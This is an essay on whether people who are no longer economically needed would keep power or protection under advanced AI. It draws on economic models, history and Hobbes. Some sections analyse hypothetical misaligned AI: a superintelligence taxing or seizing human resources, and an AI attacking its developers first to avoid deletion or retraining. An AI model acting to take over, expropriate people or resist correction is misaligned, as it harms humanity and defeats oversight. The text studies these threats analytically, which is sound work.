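Norway has shared its oil money with its citizens and remained a democracy. Its public investment fund, built from oil revenue, holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway had an honest civil service and decades of stable democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people's work. The National's *Myths and truths of the resource curse* notes that Norwegians have long working lives, and that social assistance goes only to people who are willing to work but can't find a job, or who are poor for reasons beyond their control. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can share a windfall, but it doesn't show what a democracy would do if most voters had no work.

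### Sharing power under threat

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known model of why elites share power with people who threaten them. Part of the model, as Ova (2026) summarises it in *Crisis without Collapse*, is that an elite redistributes exactly as much as it must to prevent a revolution. But money alone sometimes fails to prevent one because the elite faces a commitment problem, meaning that a strong party struggles to make others believe a promise it will later be free to break.

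Suppose each citizen lives on $10,000 a year when the elite gives nothing and $30,000 when it gives as much as it can. A revolution would take the elite's property but destroy part of the economy, leaving each citizen with $20,000 a year. Citizens can organise a revolt only about one year in ten, perhaps after a lost war or a financial crash. In such a year the elite offers them $30,000 a year forever. They don't believe it, because the elite will have no reason to pay once the danger has passed. They expect $30,000 in one year out of ten and $10,000 in the others, and they revolt because that average of $12,000 is less than the $20,000 they would have after a revolution.

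The elite can prevent a revolt by giving citizens the vote. If an elected government would pay them $25,000 a year, citizens are better off than if they revolted, and the elite keeps more than it would after a revolution. Citizens can believe the promise of future payments because the elite no longer decides whether to keep it.

If citizens could revolt in six years out of ten, payments made only in those years would average $22,000, and the elite could keep the peace without giving up power. So a frequent threat can lead to welfare where a rare one would lead to democracy. Oman fits this model only roughly. Its rulers went on spending for decades after the rebellion ended, which shows that governments sometimes pay for longer than the threat in the model would require.

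A 2014 test by Aidt and Jensen, cited by Ova, supports the part of the model about voting. It found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries. But fear of revolt doesn't explain everything that democracies do for poor people. Ova compares inequality in the United States, Britain and Finland in 2019 using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. Before taxes and benefits, the three countries had almost the same figure, between 0.505 and 0.512. Afterward, it was 0.395 in the United States, 0.366 in Britain and 0.273 in Finland. Fear of revolution among the rich seems unlikely to vary enough between these countries to explain the difference.

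A government that does fear revolt may need to make large payments to prevent it. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) presents a model in which handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but a small share can trigger it. In the model, direct payments to people also prevent conflict better than payments to local governments.

### When force is automated too

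In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite threatened with revolt can also turn to repression if that costs less than sharing. In the example, democracy costs the elite $15,000 per citizen a year. Repression by human soldiers might cost more than that once the risk of mutiny is included, since the soldiers have friends and relatives living on $10,000. If automated police could prevent any revolt for $2,000 per citizen, the elite would not need to share.

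Drago and Laine expect this to rule out the route Oman took. They think AI would let a government spot nearly every serious threat, and that cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. They add that a threatened ruler who bought off the population could go back to repression later.

Voting would also protect citizens less. Today, an elite that wants to cancel an election needs soldiers and officials who will help. If a president or a company controlled machines that did this work, an election result might have no practical effect. According to *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Advanced AI could give a very small group far more power than that.

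Timing also affects whether people would use the leverage they have. In Ova's model, people join a revolt only after a sharp fall in their living standards, and the opportunity lasts about four to nine years before they get used to the change. These figures are rough because the model is calibrated on studies of happiness. But if the model is right, slow economic obsolescence might never provoke a revolt, since each year would be only a little worse than the last. Workers still have leverage now because employers and armies need them, and they would do better to trade it for something lasting than for a few years of generous payments.

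### Would leaders lose control as well?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that most citizens could lose power but doubts that everyone would. It argues that leaders and owners would keep their power unless AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their developers or users did not intend. If AI earned no wages, all income would go to capital owners, and if it did, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. The heads of a few dominant states and companies would have AI advisers to warn them of any danger to their position, and they would be few enough to make a deal with each other. Its rough guess is that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

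This is a good reason to expect that the protectors would be human if AI does what it is told. A few rulers with families and ordinary feelings might well choose to be generous, but that wouldn't give ordinary citizens any power of their own. The notes accept that states would lose an incentive to serve these citizens, and describe this as a route to power for a small number of owners, executives and officials.

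Another, more hopeful point in the notes is that a gradual process would give people time to see what was happening and respond, and that each person might have an AI system that represented her political interests. Such a system could tell a voter precisely how a new law would harm her, but this would help her less if her government had stopped caring how she voted.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe trends that reinforce one another but leave out the opposition those trends would provoke. He compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Workers who expected to become obsolete might likewise organise against AI while employers still needed them, and a government might then restrict AI or share its gains. Jedlička thinks the biggest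 disruption could come from people anticipating advanced AI, before it arrives.

This objection is strongest for the next few years, while strikes and votes can still change what governments do. Gradual disempowerment therefore isn't inevitable, but conflict could also speed it up. A government frightened by mass protest would have a stronger reason to automate its police. Once force is automated, people might object as strongly as ever but have little effect.

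### People who can't work today

Governments already spend heavily on people whose work they don't need. Pensioners and many severely disabled people pay little or no tax on earnings and could not overthrow a government. If states cared only about taxes and soldiers, they would spend much less on both groups. So Drago and Laine's claim that powerful organisations don't look after people out of goodness is too strong, at least for democracies.

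Pensioners vote, and courts will enforce their legal right to a pension. Most workers also have older relatives and expect to grow old themselves, so they have both selfish and generous reasons to support pensions. Someone disabled from birth may never have paid into the system, but she too has a legal right to support, and people who will never need it themselves still think she should have it.

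All of this shows that people needn't be productive to be safe, but the evidence comes from countries whose governments still depend on other people's work. A government that cut off pensioners would anger the workers, soldiers and officials who love them. If nobody's work were needed, it could anger everyone without losing much. Disabled people have also lost protection before, when voting and independent courts disappeared. Nazi Germany, whose propaganda presented disabled people as a burden on the productive, murdered about 70,000 of them in gas chambers in 1940 and 1941. Hitler halted the gassings after relatives and clergy protested, when he needed public support for the war, but doctors went on killing patients by other means.

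Sympathy would still matter after economic obsolescence. Politicians would have parents and neighbours who couldn't earn a living, and in a very rich economy generosity might cost them almost nothing. If feeding everyone took 1% of national income, even a selfish ruler might agree to it to avoid feeling guilty. But relying on sympathy for centuries would be unwise, because a single ruler who felt differently could end the support.

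### Binding a government in advance

Citizens could try to get laws passed that guarantee them financial support while governments still need them. Economists and AI researchers have published several proposals for such support in 2026. Most deal with how to raise the money and share it out, which is a separate question from whether a later government could stop paying.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and AI companies charge for. At a 10% rate, a company would pay $0.10 on every dollar of tokens it billed. The tax would apply only to final use, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. Cloud computing companies would check the token counts. Each government would collect tax on the AI used in its own country, so countries that only import AI would also get some revenue.

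At that rate, the tax would not raise enough for people to live on. If the average resident used $200 worth of AI services a month, it would raise $20 per resident. Average use would have to reach $3,000 a month before the tax could pay everyone $300 a month, or roughly $10 a day. Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt the tax before they lose their incentive to do so. That would help to get it passed, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem, because a later government could repeal the tax or keep the money. The tax would also make government revenue depend more on AI and less on people.

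*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) suggests a surcharge on large firms that make exceptional profits from automation. The government would return the money through tax credits for workers or lower payroll taxes. This could help someone whose wages had fallen, but the tax credits wouldn't help someone without a job. Myerson would tax AI to subsidise education, especially in places that have lost many jobs. That might preserve the skills people need to understand and challenge their government, but it wouldn't give them an income. A later government could end either scheme by changing the tax law.

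Another plan would save some of the money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests a levy on the value AI produces, together with a robot tax, a wealth tax and incentives to keep computing inside the country. In the simulation, paying the levy out to citizens reduces inequality most but leaves no public savings. Putting it into a national investment fund builds a public stake in the automated economy but reduces inequality less in the near term. A fund is harder to abolish than an annual payment if its rules protect the capital, as Norway's do. However, the government that citizens are trying to constrain would control a very large sum.

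*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares many such policies, assuming that AI eventually does all essential work. In the model, economic growth then depends on computers and robots, whose owners receive almost all the income. Only policies that spread that income would reduce inequality for long. The paper favours either a universal basic income financed by taxes on capital, or universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital itself.

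These two policies could pay the same amount but differ in how easily a government could stop them. Suppose the machines earn $40,000 a year for every citizen. A 25% tax on that income would pay each citizen $10,000, and so would giving citizens a quarter of the shares. A government could end the tax-financed income with one vote on the budget. To end the dividends, it would have to take shares away from millions of owners, and large investors might fear losing theirs too. Basic capital therefore comes closer to solving the commitment problem, as long as the powerful still need secure property rights among themselves. The policy would also have to stop people from selling their shares in a hard year. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply.

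A constitutional right to an income would be harder to repeal than an ordinary law, but its wording would matter. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's oil fund but not the annual dividend the fund has paid residents since 1982. When the governor cut the payment roughly in half in 2016, the state's supreme court upheld his decision. A useful constitutional right would have to set the amount of the payment, link it to the cost of living and let any citizen sue for it.

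Even then, somebody has to make the government obey the court. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a future in which people keep their votes while AI takes over the real decisions. In the simulation, humans irreversibly lose control after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 if there are procedures for challenging those decisions. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and are weak evidence about the real world. But the underlying problem is real, because courts rely on officials and police to carry out their rulings. If the police were machines that obeyed only the president, she could ignore a ruling against her. A right to an income would bind her only if those machines also had to obey the courts and she couldn't change that on her own.

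## Would a stronger AI have reasons of its own to spare people?

If the machines that enforced the law obeyed no human, people would have to rely on whatever reasons the machines had for keeping them alive and supplied. The hardest case is a superintelligence that cares nothing for people, rather than one that might repay past kindness.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even this AI would usually not take everything. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, borrows theories that explain why kings and bandits sometimes restrain themselves. The AI in his model wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which it can either buy or steal from people. Thompson then makes the people in his model weaker step by step and works out whether the AI would still leave them something.

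### When people can punish the AI or move away

At first, people are strong enough to punish theft by fining the AI or cutting off some of its electricity and computing power. They will do this only if the theft costs them more than the punishment does. Suppose the AI could steal $50 million worth of zinc, and recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost $10 million. People would punish the theft, so an AI that expects this buys the zinc instead. If it steals only $5 million worth, punishing it would cost more than the zinc is worth, so the AI gets away with it. Thompson points out that societies already tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

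Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but that equally strong AIs control neighbouring territories. If the local AI took all the zinc, people would move some of their production to a rival's territory, and the local AI would collect less from then on. A patient AI therefore takes little enough that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It restrains the AI only if some rival would take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder. If the AIs agreed on a common rate, people would gain nothing by moving.

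People would also need something useful to offer. An AI has a reason to attract zinc producers, but not people whose work it can do more cheaply itself. Rich countries similarly compete for foreign surgeons but turn away refugees.

### One ruler and no way out

People might be unable to leave, because the AIs collude or because one is far stronger than the rest. In that case, Thompson relies on the economist Mancur Olson's comparison of a bandit who robs a village and moves on with one who stays and robs it every year. The bandit who stays does better by taking only part of the harvest, because the villagers will then plant again. A ruler's stake in the long-run output of the people it takes from is called an encompassing interest, and it gives the ruler a reason to take less now.

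Whether the AI taxes people or takes everything depends on four quantities. If it seizes everything, it gets S that year. People then have little reason to produce, so it gets only s in each later year. If it instead taxes them lightly enough that they keep producing, it gets T every year. The fourth quantity, the discount factor δ (delta), is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the AI's patience. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values $100 next year as much as $90 now.

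Taxing people forever is worth T/(1 − δ) to the AI, and seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose that S is 100, T is 20 and s is 5. The condition becomes 95δ ≥ 80, so δ must be at least about 0.84. An AI with a δ of 0.9 gets 200 from taxing and 145 from seizing, so it taxes. At 0.8 it gets 100 from taxing and 120 from seizing, so it takes everything. It never buys the zinc, because it always gets more from taxing. People get nothing in return for the tax, which Thompson counts as a kind of theft.

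Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because an AI with backup copies has no natural lifespan and so most of its existence lies in the future. He therefore warns that giving AI only short-term goals, which has been proposed as a way to make it safer, could backfire. A powerful AI with such goals would have more reason to take everything at once.

An AI's patience also depends on what it could do with the resources today. Suppose it could use seized land and zinc to build machines that increased its wealth by 30% a year. Then $100 next year would be worth only about $77 to it now, which is a δ of 0.77. In the example above, it would take everything even if it expected to live forever, unless human output was also growing quickly.

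Thompson also thinks the AI might limit its own power. People who fear sudden confiscation invest less, so the AI could gain by promising a fixed tax rate or a fair hearing before it took anything. But it would face the same commitment problem as an elite that promises payments to prevent a revolt. Nobody could make it keep its promise, so people could rely only on its interest in getting more zinc in the future.

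In his conclusion, Thompson applies the same reasoning to an AI that enslaves people. An owner who wants to get as much as possible from its slaves over many years would leave them enough to stay productive. It would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased their output, and would avoid torture if torture reduced it. He describes this as a shield against gratuitous cruelty.

An owner's financial interest protects people only from cruelty that costs the owner money. Many Caribbean sugar planters found it cheaper to work enslaved people to death and buy replacements than to keep them healthy. It also doesn't protect people who can no longer work. Some slaveholders in the American colonies freed the old and sick to avoid the cost of feeding them, and some colonies passed laws to stop this.

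### Only one chance to take

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc, so it has no future income to protect. Thompson argues that people could still defend themselves by producing only enough for their own use. The AI would then find little to steal, and if it wanted more, it would have to pay in advance for zinc that people had not yet produced. He adapts this argument from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

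The AI pays if the zinc is worth more to it, even after discounting for the wait, than what it could gain by ignoring people. Suppose it would gain 10 later from the trade, or 8 now from spending its effort elsewhere. It pays if it values a later gain at 80% or more of an immediate one. Otherwise it ignores people, and they carry on at subsistence.

This defence protects zinc that hasn't been produced yet, but not the mine. An AI that can run the mine itself has no need to pay miners and would lose nothing if they went on strike.

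Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. That is reassuring as long as people still produce something the AI wants.

### When people produce less and less

Thompson doesn't work out what happens as human output shrinks, but his condition for a single ruler is easy to extend. S stays at 100, because an obsolete miner's land still has zinc under it. If people produce a tenth as much, T falls from 20 to 2 and s from 5 to 0.5, so the AI's δ must be at least 98/99.5, or about 0.985. The AI would need 50 years of taxes to collect as much as it could seize today. If people produce nothing, T and s are both zero and the condition becomes 100δ ≥ 100, which no δ below 1 meets, so even an extremely patient AI would take everything.

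People's position is even worse if the AI has to provide for those it keeps. The letter writer who earns $2 a day and needs $10 to live would cost such a ruler $8 a day. A more patient ruler would then have less reason to keep her, because it would take more years of losses into account.

Thompson expects human output to stay valuable because of comparative advantage, but a person's work could still be worth less than it costs to support her.

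An AI could give up a lot by sparing people if land or energy were scarce. Crops typically turn less than 1% of the sunlight that falls on them into food, while solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. A field that feeds one person could therefore supply machines with at least 20 times as much energy. An AI short of power would leave that person the field only if their work was worth more to it than the electricity.

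Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, fears that human elites, too, might see no reason for most people to exist once they no longer needed workers, because machines could provide the same services using less energy. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely catastrophe. Guilt or affection might also restrain human elites, whereas the AI in Thompson's model feels neither.

Medieval England's kings protected the country's Jews, who had few other defenders, and taxed their moneylending heavily. By 1290, decades of these taxes and a ban on lending at interest had left the community poor, so the king had little income from it left to lose. Edward I then expelled all of them, and Parliament granted him a large tax. Religious hostility played a large part in the expulsion, but it had also existed during the years of protection.

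### Would it be easier to leave people alone?

An AI might spare people it had no use for if it would lose more by fighting them than it would gain by taking their property. Suppose it would gain 100 by seizing everything but lose 120 in wrecked factories and wasted effort. It would then leave people alone, however little they produced. But their safety would depend on the damage they could do, and a more capable AI might win with much less damage. If its losses fell to 10, it would gain a net 90 by attacking.

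Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligence would not ignore Earth, as some people expect it to, just because there is so much more matter and energy elsewhere. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, because being able to afford the money easily doesn't give Arnault a reason to hand it over.

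Yudkowsky is right that needing few resources to spare people isn't in itself a reason to spare them. But if it took so few, a very weak reason would be enough. For instance, an AI that wasn't sure what it would need later might keep people in case they became useful, much as governments keep seeds from crops that nobody grows. But a seed bank needs only a small sample of each crop. An AI could likewise keep its options open with a few thousand people, so this wouldn't give it a reason to feed the other eight billion.

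The early stages might also be more dangerous than the size of the solar system suggests. An AI would start out on Earth and might want the existing mines, power stations and chip factories long before it could build anything around the Sun.

Even an AI that wanted nothing from people could harm them by accident. Thompson considers an AI that has little reason to steal because it is self-sufficient, but whose factories pollute. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, and would try harder to reach a deal the more it harmed them. But obsolete people might have nothing to offer that such an AI wanted.

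### How stronger animals treat weaker ones

Some writers look to relations between species for evidence, since animals often tolerate others they could easily kill. Ethiopian wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys without attacking the young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists think the wolves find rodents easier to catch near the monkeys, and the monkeys may gain some protection from other predators. The wolves rely heavily on rodents. *Competition between sympatric wolf taxa* reports rodent remains in 93% of Ethiopian wolf droppings, compared with 47% for African wolves, which also eat livestock. A wolf that attacked young monkeys might get one meal but lose a good place to hunt.

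The monkeys help the wolves catch rodents simply by being there, without working for them or agreeing to anything. People might be useful to an AI in some equally accidental way. But the arrangement depends on the wolves having no better way to hunt, and a superintelligence would be very good at finding better ways to do things.

People could exterminate bees, but they need bees to pollinate crops. Californian almond growers rent around two million hives every spring, which gives beekeepers a reason to keep the bees healthy. If a cheap machine could pollinate almonds, the growers would stop paying for hives. Bees would then depend on people who liked honey or cared about bees for their own sake.

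Orangutans are closer to the position of obsolete people. They can do things that people can't, such as living high in the rainforest without equipment, but nobody needs them to. Companies have cleared much of their forest for timber and palm oil, usually without any hostility toward them. Many of the remaining orangutans live in forests that governments protect, partly because some people care about orangutans.

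Being useful doesn't guarantee a good life either. People keep more than 20 billion chickens, far more than would exist if nobody ate them, and raise most of them in crowded sheds because that makes meat and eggs cheaper. An AI that needed people could keep them in large numbers and still treat them badly.

People have one advantage over all these animals because they could talk to an AI and make agreements with it, whereas orangutans, for example, can't negotiate with a palm oil company.

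### Giving AI systems a reason to trade

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to make such agreements enforceable. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. The paper is mainly concerned with AIs of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with ours. Such an AI could do people great harm, but it might lose an all-out fight.

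Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has a reason to delete or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. The payoffs are invented numbers, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
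|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving it alone. If it doesn't attack, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

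A contract not to fight wouldn't solve the problem, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. In the model, each completed trade is worth only 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends all trade. If they keep trading, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than it could have gained by attacking.

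This calculation gives a trade many years away the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future trades would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each side valued the next trade at 99.9% of the current one, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would be worth more. For trading to be worth more than attacking, each trade would have to be worth more than 99.94% of the one before it. That requirement is modest if they trade every day, since the value of a trade could then fall by about 20% over a year, but very demanding if they trade once a year.

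Even when both sides would gain more from trade, each might attack because it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs legal rights would help here too, by signalling that people intend to keep the peace.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious violence today. In an experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and they became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. Both studies support this idea, but they concern human groups that each had something to offer the other.

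Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not protect people who had nothing left to trade. People could sell land and minerals only until the AI had bought what it wanted. After that, peace would depend on the value of human work. Like Noah Smith, they think human work could stay valuable for a very long time if the AI were short of computer chips, but not if it were short of energy. They hope a powerful AI would end an energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and would then be limited by chips again.

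They also suggest keeping people useful through a law that would forbid AI systems from improving at tasks people still do better. This might work while people can enforce it. But the AIs would have to give up cheaper ways of doing things, and their reason to obey would weaken as they came to need people less.

People might still have some bargaining power if they could make a war destructive enough. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side is equally likely to win. Each side could expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both would be better off with any peaceful split that gave each more than 40%. By the same reasoning, a much stronger AI with a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of resources could expect about 98% from fighting, so people could get at most about 2% by negotiating.

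In a vast machine economy, 2% might be more than enough for everyone to live well. People could demand that share even if they could do no useful work, because the AI would be giving it to them to avoid a fight. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible system that would automatically destroy resources if an AI took over. It would be dangerous because it might go off by mistake, and an AI able to disable it would no longer have to share. If an AI could win with certainty and almost no damage, and had no use for human work, Salib and Goldstein conclude that "We are dead either way," whether or not people give it rights.

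Salib and Goldstein reject a simpler proposal, to promise AI systems that nobody will delete them. People would have to give something up to keep this promise, and doing so would create no new wealth, so an AI would have good reason to expect them to break it. As evidence, they point out that people rarely give up even a little to spare farm animals great suffering. Their argument works just as well with the roles reversed. If a superintelligence promised to feed people who had nothing to trade and no way to hurt it, keeping the promise would only use up its resources, so those people would have just as much reason to doubt it.

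## Why would obedience be asked in return for protection, and would it be owed?

Someone who can't pay for what she needs can still offer to obey. A protector with no use for human work could therefore keep people alive and ask for their obedience in return. In the 1960s, two sociologists in the United States explained why the weaker party so often accepts such terms.

### How dependence gives power

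Emerson (1962) argues in *Power-Dependence Relations* that calling a person powerful requires saying over whom, since someone who dominates one acquaintance may give way to another. He defines power as the amount of resistance one party could overcome in the other. His central claim is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba). B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

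He illustrates this with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and who take turns. A third child then moves in nearby and befriends only A. Now that A has someone else to play with, B starts agreeing to A's proposals more often. A slowly comes to dominate B, although neither child has become stronger or cleverer, and perhaps neither understands what has happened.

An employer has power over a worker who needs her wages, but she also has some power over him if he would struggle to replace her. Emerson calls the difference between the two a power advantage. Economic obsolescence would make the protector's advantage about as large as it can be, because people would need food and safety from a party that needed nothing from them.

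According to Emerson, four changes can make such a relationship more equal. The weaker party can want less of what the stronger one provides, or find other suppliers. Several weak parties can combine, so that the stronger one can no longer turn from one of them to another. Or they can give the stronger party status, so that it may come to value what only they can give. Emerson notes that status works well for this because many people want it badly and it is easy to give.

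Weaker people may also change their values so that obeying hurts less, which Emerson calls cost reduction. A worker who hates flattering his boss might persuade himself that the boss deserves the praise. He would feel better, but the boss could still make new demands. People under a protector might likewise come to approve of rules they once resented, and so obey more willingly without gaining any power.

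Emerson reports experiments in which people conformed more to a group when they cared more about what it offered, and less when other groups accepted them. Most people need food more than membership in any particular group, so they would presumably conform even more to a protector that fed them.

Blau (1964), in *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, used Emerson's list to explain where power comes from. A person who regularly needs a service can give something useful in return, get the service from someone else, take it by force, or do without it. If she can do none of these, she has to comply with the supplier's wishes. Blau compares the compliance she gives in exchange to money and credit, because the supplier can draw on it later for whatever he wants.

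He adds that regular benefits change what people count as a loss. A new employee may see her salary as a reward, but after a few years losing it would feel like a punishment. A protector that had paid people an allowance for ten years could likewise frighten them just by mentioning that the payments might stop.

### Which ways out would stay open?

Economically obsolete people could not repay a protector with work. Some could still offer land or human company, but many own no land, and an AI system might not want company. People could give a protector status, as Emerson suggests, without giving anything up, but this would work only if the protector cared what they thought of it.

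People could leave a protector only if another were willing to take them. Blau measures a person's dependence on a supplier by the gap between what he provides and her next best alternative. Suppose an owner of AI companies gives a woman $30 a day, and a public kitchen would give her $12 worth of food and shelter. The owner can threaten her with a loss of $18 a day. If the kitchen improved until it was worth $25, the threat would shrink to $5, even if she never ate there. A modest public alternative could therefore limit what private protectors asked of people, as long as its own managers did not make the same demands.

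Force would be a poor option against automated police, but people could do without many things. Blau points out that religious and political ideals can free people from those who control material goods by making those goods matter less to them. A woman who had learned to live contentedly on $10 a day would lose little if the owner threatened to cut her $30 to $10. But she could not learn to live without food, so an owner that could cut her to nothing would keep most of its power over her. She would gain more independence from a garden that fed her than from learning to be content with less.

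The remaining option is to band together, as workers have done against employers for centuries. Emerson explains how this can limit what people in authority ask for. A dean can make a professor hand in his grades on time because the other professors support the demand, but they would side with the professor if the dean told him to polish the dean's car. Obsolete people could similarly agree among themselves which orders to obey. But even a million people whose work nobody wants couldn't threaten to stop working, as professors can. They could withhold only their cooperation, approval and good behaviour.

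### A contract for a man who could not feed himself

Number 43 in the Formulae of Tours, an eighth-century collection of model legal texts that scribes in the Frankish kingdom filled in with names, describes someone in this position. In the translation in the Ames Foundation's *Documents of Continental Feudalism*, a man tells a lord that he has no means to feed and clothe himself and has therefore asked to come under the lord's protection. Historians call this transaction commendation.

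The lord agrees to supply food and clothing as far as the man earns them by his service. In return, the man agrees to serve for life in ways "becoming to a freeman" and gives up any right to leave. The Latin text has *servicium vel obsequium*, which covers both work and deference. Whoever tries to break the agreement must pay the other a sum that the model leaves blank, and the agreement still holds. They sign two copies.

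Before he signed, the man could have gone to a different lord. The contract took away that option, so he remained dependent after his need had passed. Three Frankish kings later restricted other men in a similar way. In 847, they told every free man to choose a lord, but forbade him to leave that lord without just cause and forbade anyone else to take him in if he did. In Blau's terms, the lords had agreed not to compete for dependants. A few large owners of AI could make the same agreement.

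The man had some legal protection. He remained free, and the penalty for breaking the agreement applied to the lord too. Under a royal order of 816, a man could leave a lord who had tried to enslave him unjustly, plotted against his life, slept with his wife, attacked him with a drawn sword, or failed to defend him when able to. These protections depended on a king who was stronger than the lord and willing to enforce the order.

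People with property got better terms. In another model text, a couple give their estate to a church but keep the use of it until both have died. They promise to look after it, and say nothing about obeying the bishop. Rio (2008), in *High and Low*, mentions a man named Cozbert who in 816 listed everything he expected from the monastery of St Gall each year, including shoes and clothing. Rio argues that the model texts show a range of bargains, with different duties and benefits, whereas historians have often assumed that lords forced poorer people into dependence. Sirks, in *Dependencies in the Formulae in the Frankish Kingdom*, concludes from other Frankish collections that a person's subjection to another was valid only if a document recorded it.

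The man who commended himself was hungry but not obsolete, because he could plough, carry and fight. The lord promised to feed him only as far as his services deserved, and the text does not say what he would get if he became too ill to work.

In 1020, Bishop Fulbert of Chartres wrote to the Duke of Aquitaine that a man who had sworn loyalty to a lord must not injure the lord's body, betray his secrets, or damage his honour or property. To earn a holding of land, Fulbert added, the man must also give advice and help. An obsolete person could easily promise to do no harm, but a protector with better advisers and stronger machines would gain nothing from her advice or help.

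### What obedience is worth to a protector that needs no help

Blau's comparison of obedience with money works best when the obedient person can do useful things. A lord could send his man to mend a fence one week and to war the next. A protector with machines for both jobs would gain nothing by giving a person either order. Blau says that a very powerful supplier may turn away people who have only compliance to offer, because he already has so much of it.

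Obedience could still save a protector money. Suppose it costs $3,650 a year to feed and house a woman, and watching and policing her costs another $500 if she resists but $50 if she obeys willingly. Her obedience is worth $450 a year, about an eighth of what she costs to keep. A protector that cared only about money would not keep her for that. But if it had already decided to keep her, out of sympathy or because a law required it, it would save $450 a year by making obedience a condition of her protection.

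The more trouble people could cause, the more their obedience is worth to a protector. The Gulf monarchies that support their citizens largely in exchange for political quiet have had reason to fear revolt. If machines could police a resisting woman for $60 a year, and her willing obedience would reduce that by only $10, her protector would have less reason to want it. But the protector could also enforce petty orders that were previously too expensive to enforce.

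Some protectors might want deference. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gives a practical reason in *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan*. When people see others honouring a man, they assume he is powerful and become more willing to obey him, which makes him more powerful. This would help an owner with rivals, but an AI system that no one could challenge would gain nothing from it. Human protectors may also enjoy deference for its own sake, and they can ask for feelings as well as behaviour. In an Anglo-Saxon oath in the Internet Medieval Source Book's *"Feudal" Oaths of Fidelity*, a man promises his lord to "love all which he loves and shun all which he shuns".

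A well-meaning protector might also need obedience to protect people. If a dam is about to burst, the protector can't keep a valley's residents safe unless they leave when told to. It would have the same reason to give orders about epidemics, or to stop people from attacking one another. These orders would benefit the people who followed them, whereas an order to praise the protector would not.

People who think their protector's demands are fair often come to feel they ought to obey. Blau describes how they express their approval to one another and put pressure on anyone who disobeys, which turns the superior's power into accepted authority. He thinks the very powerful can be fair more easily, because they don't need to ask for as much. But people can feel obliged to someone they owe nothing, so it takes a moral argument to show that they have a duty.

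### Hobbes on promises made in fear

The best-known argument that protection creates a duty to obey is in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). In the decade before, he had seen civil war in England, the execution of the king and the rise of a republic that relied on its army. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains, he thought that almost any government was better than civil war, so people should submit to a ruler with absolute authority.

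Hobbes writes in *Of the Liberty of Subjects* that "the end of obedience is protection," where "end" means purpose. He argues that people are naturally free, so they can acquire a duty only by their own act. They take on the duty to obey when they promise, for the sake of safety, to treat the ruler's actions as their own.

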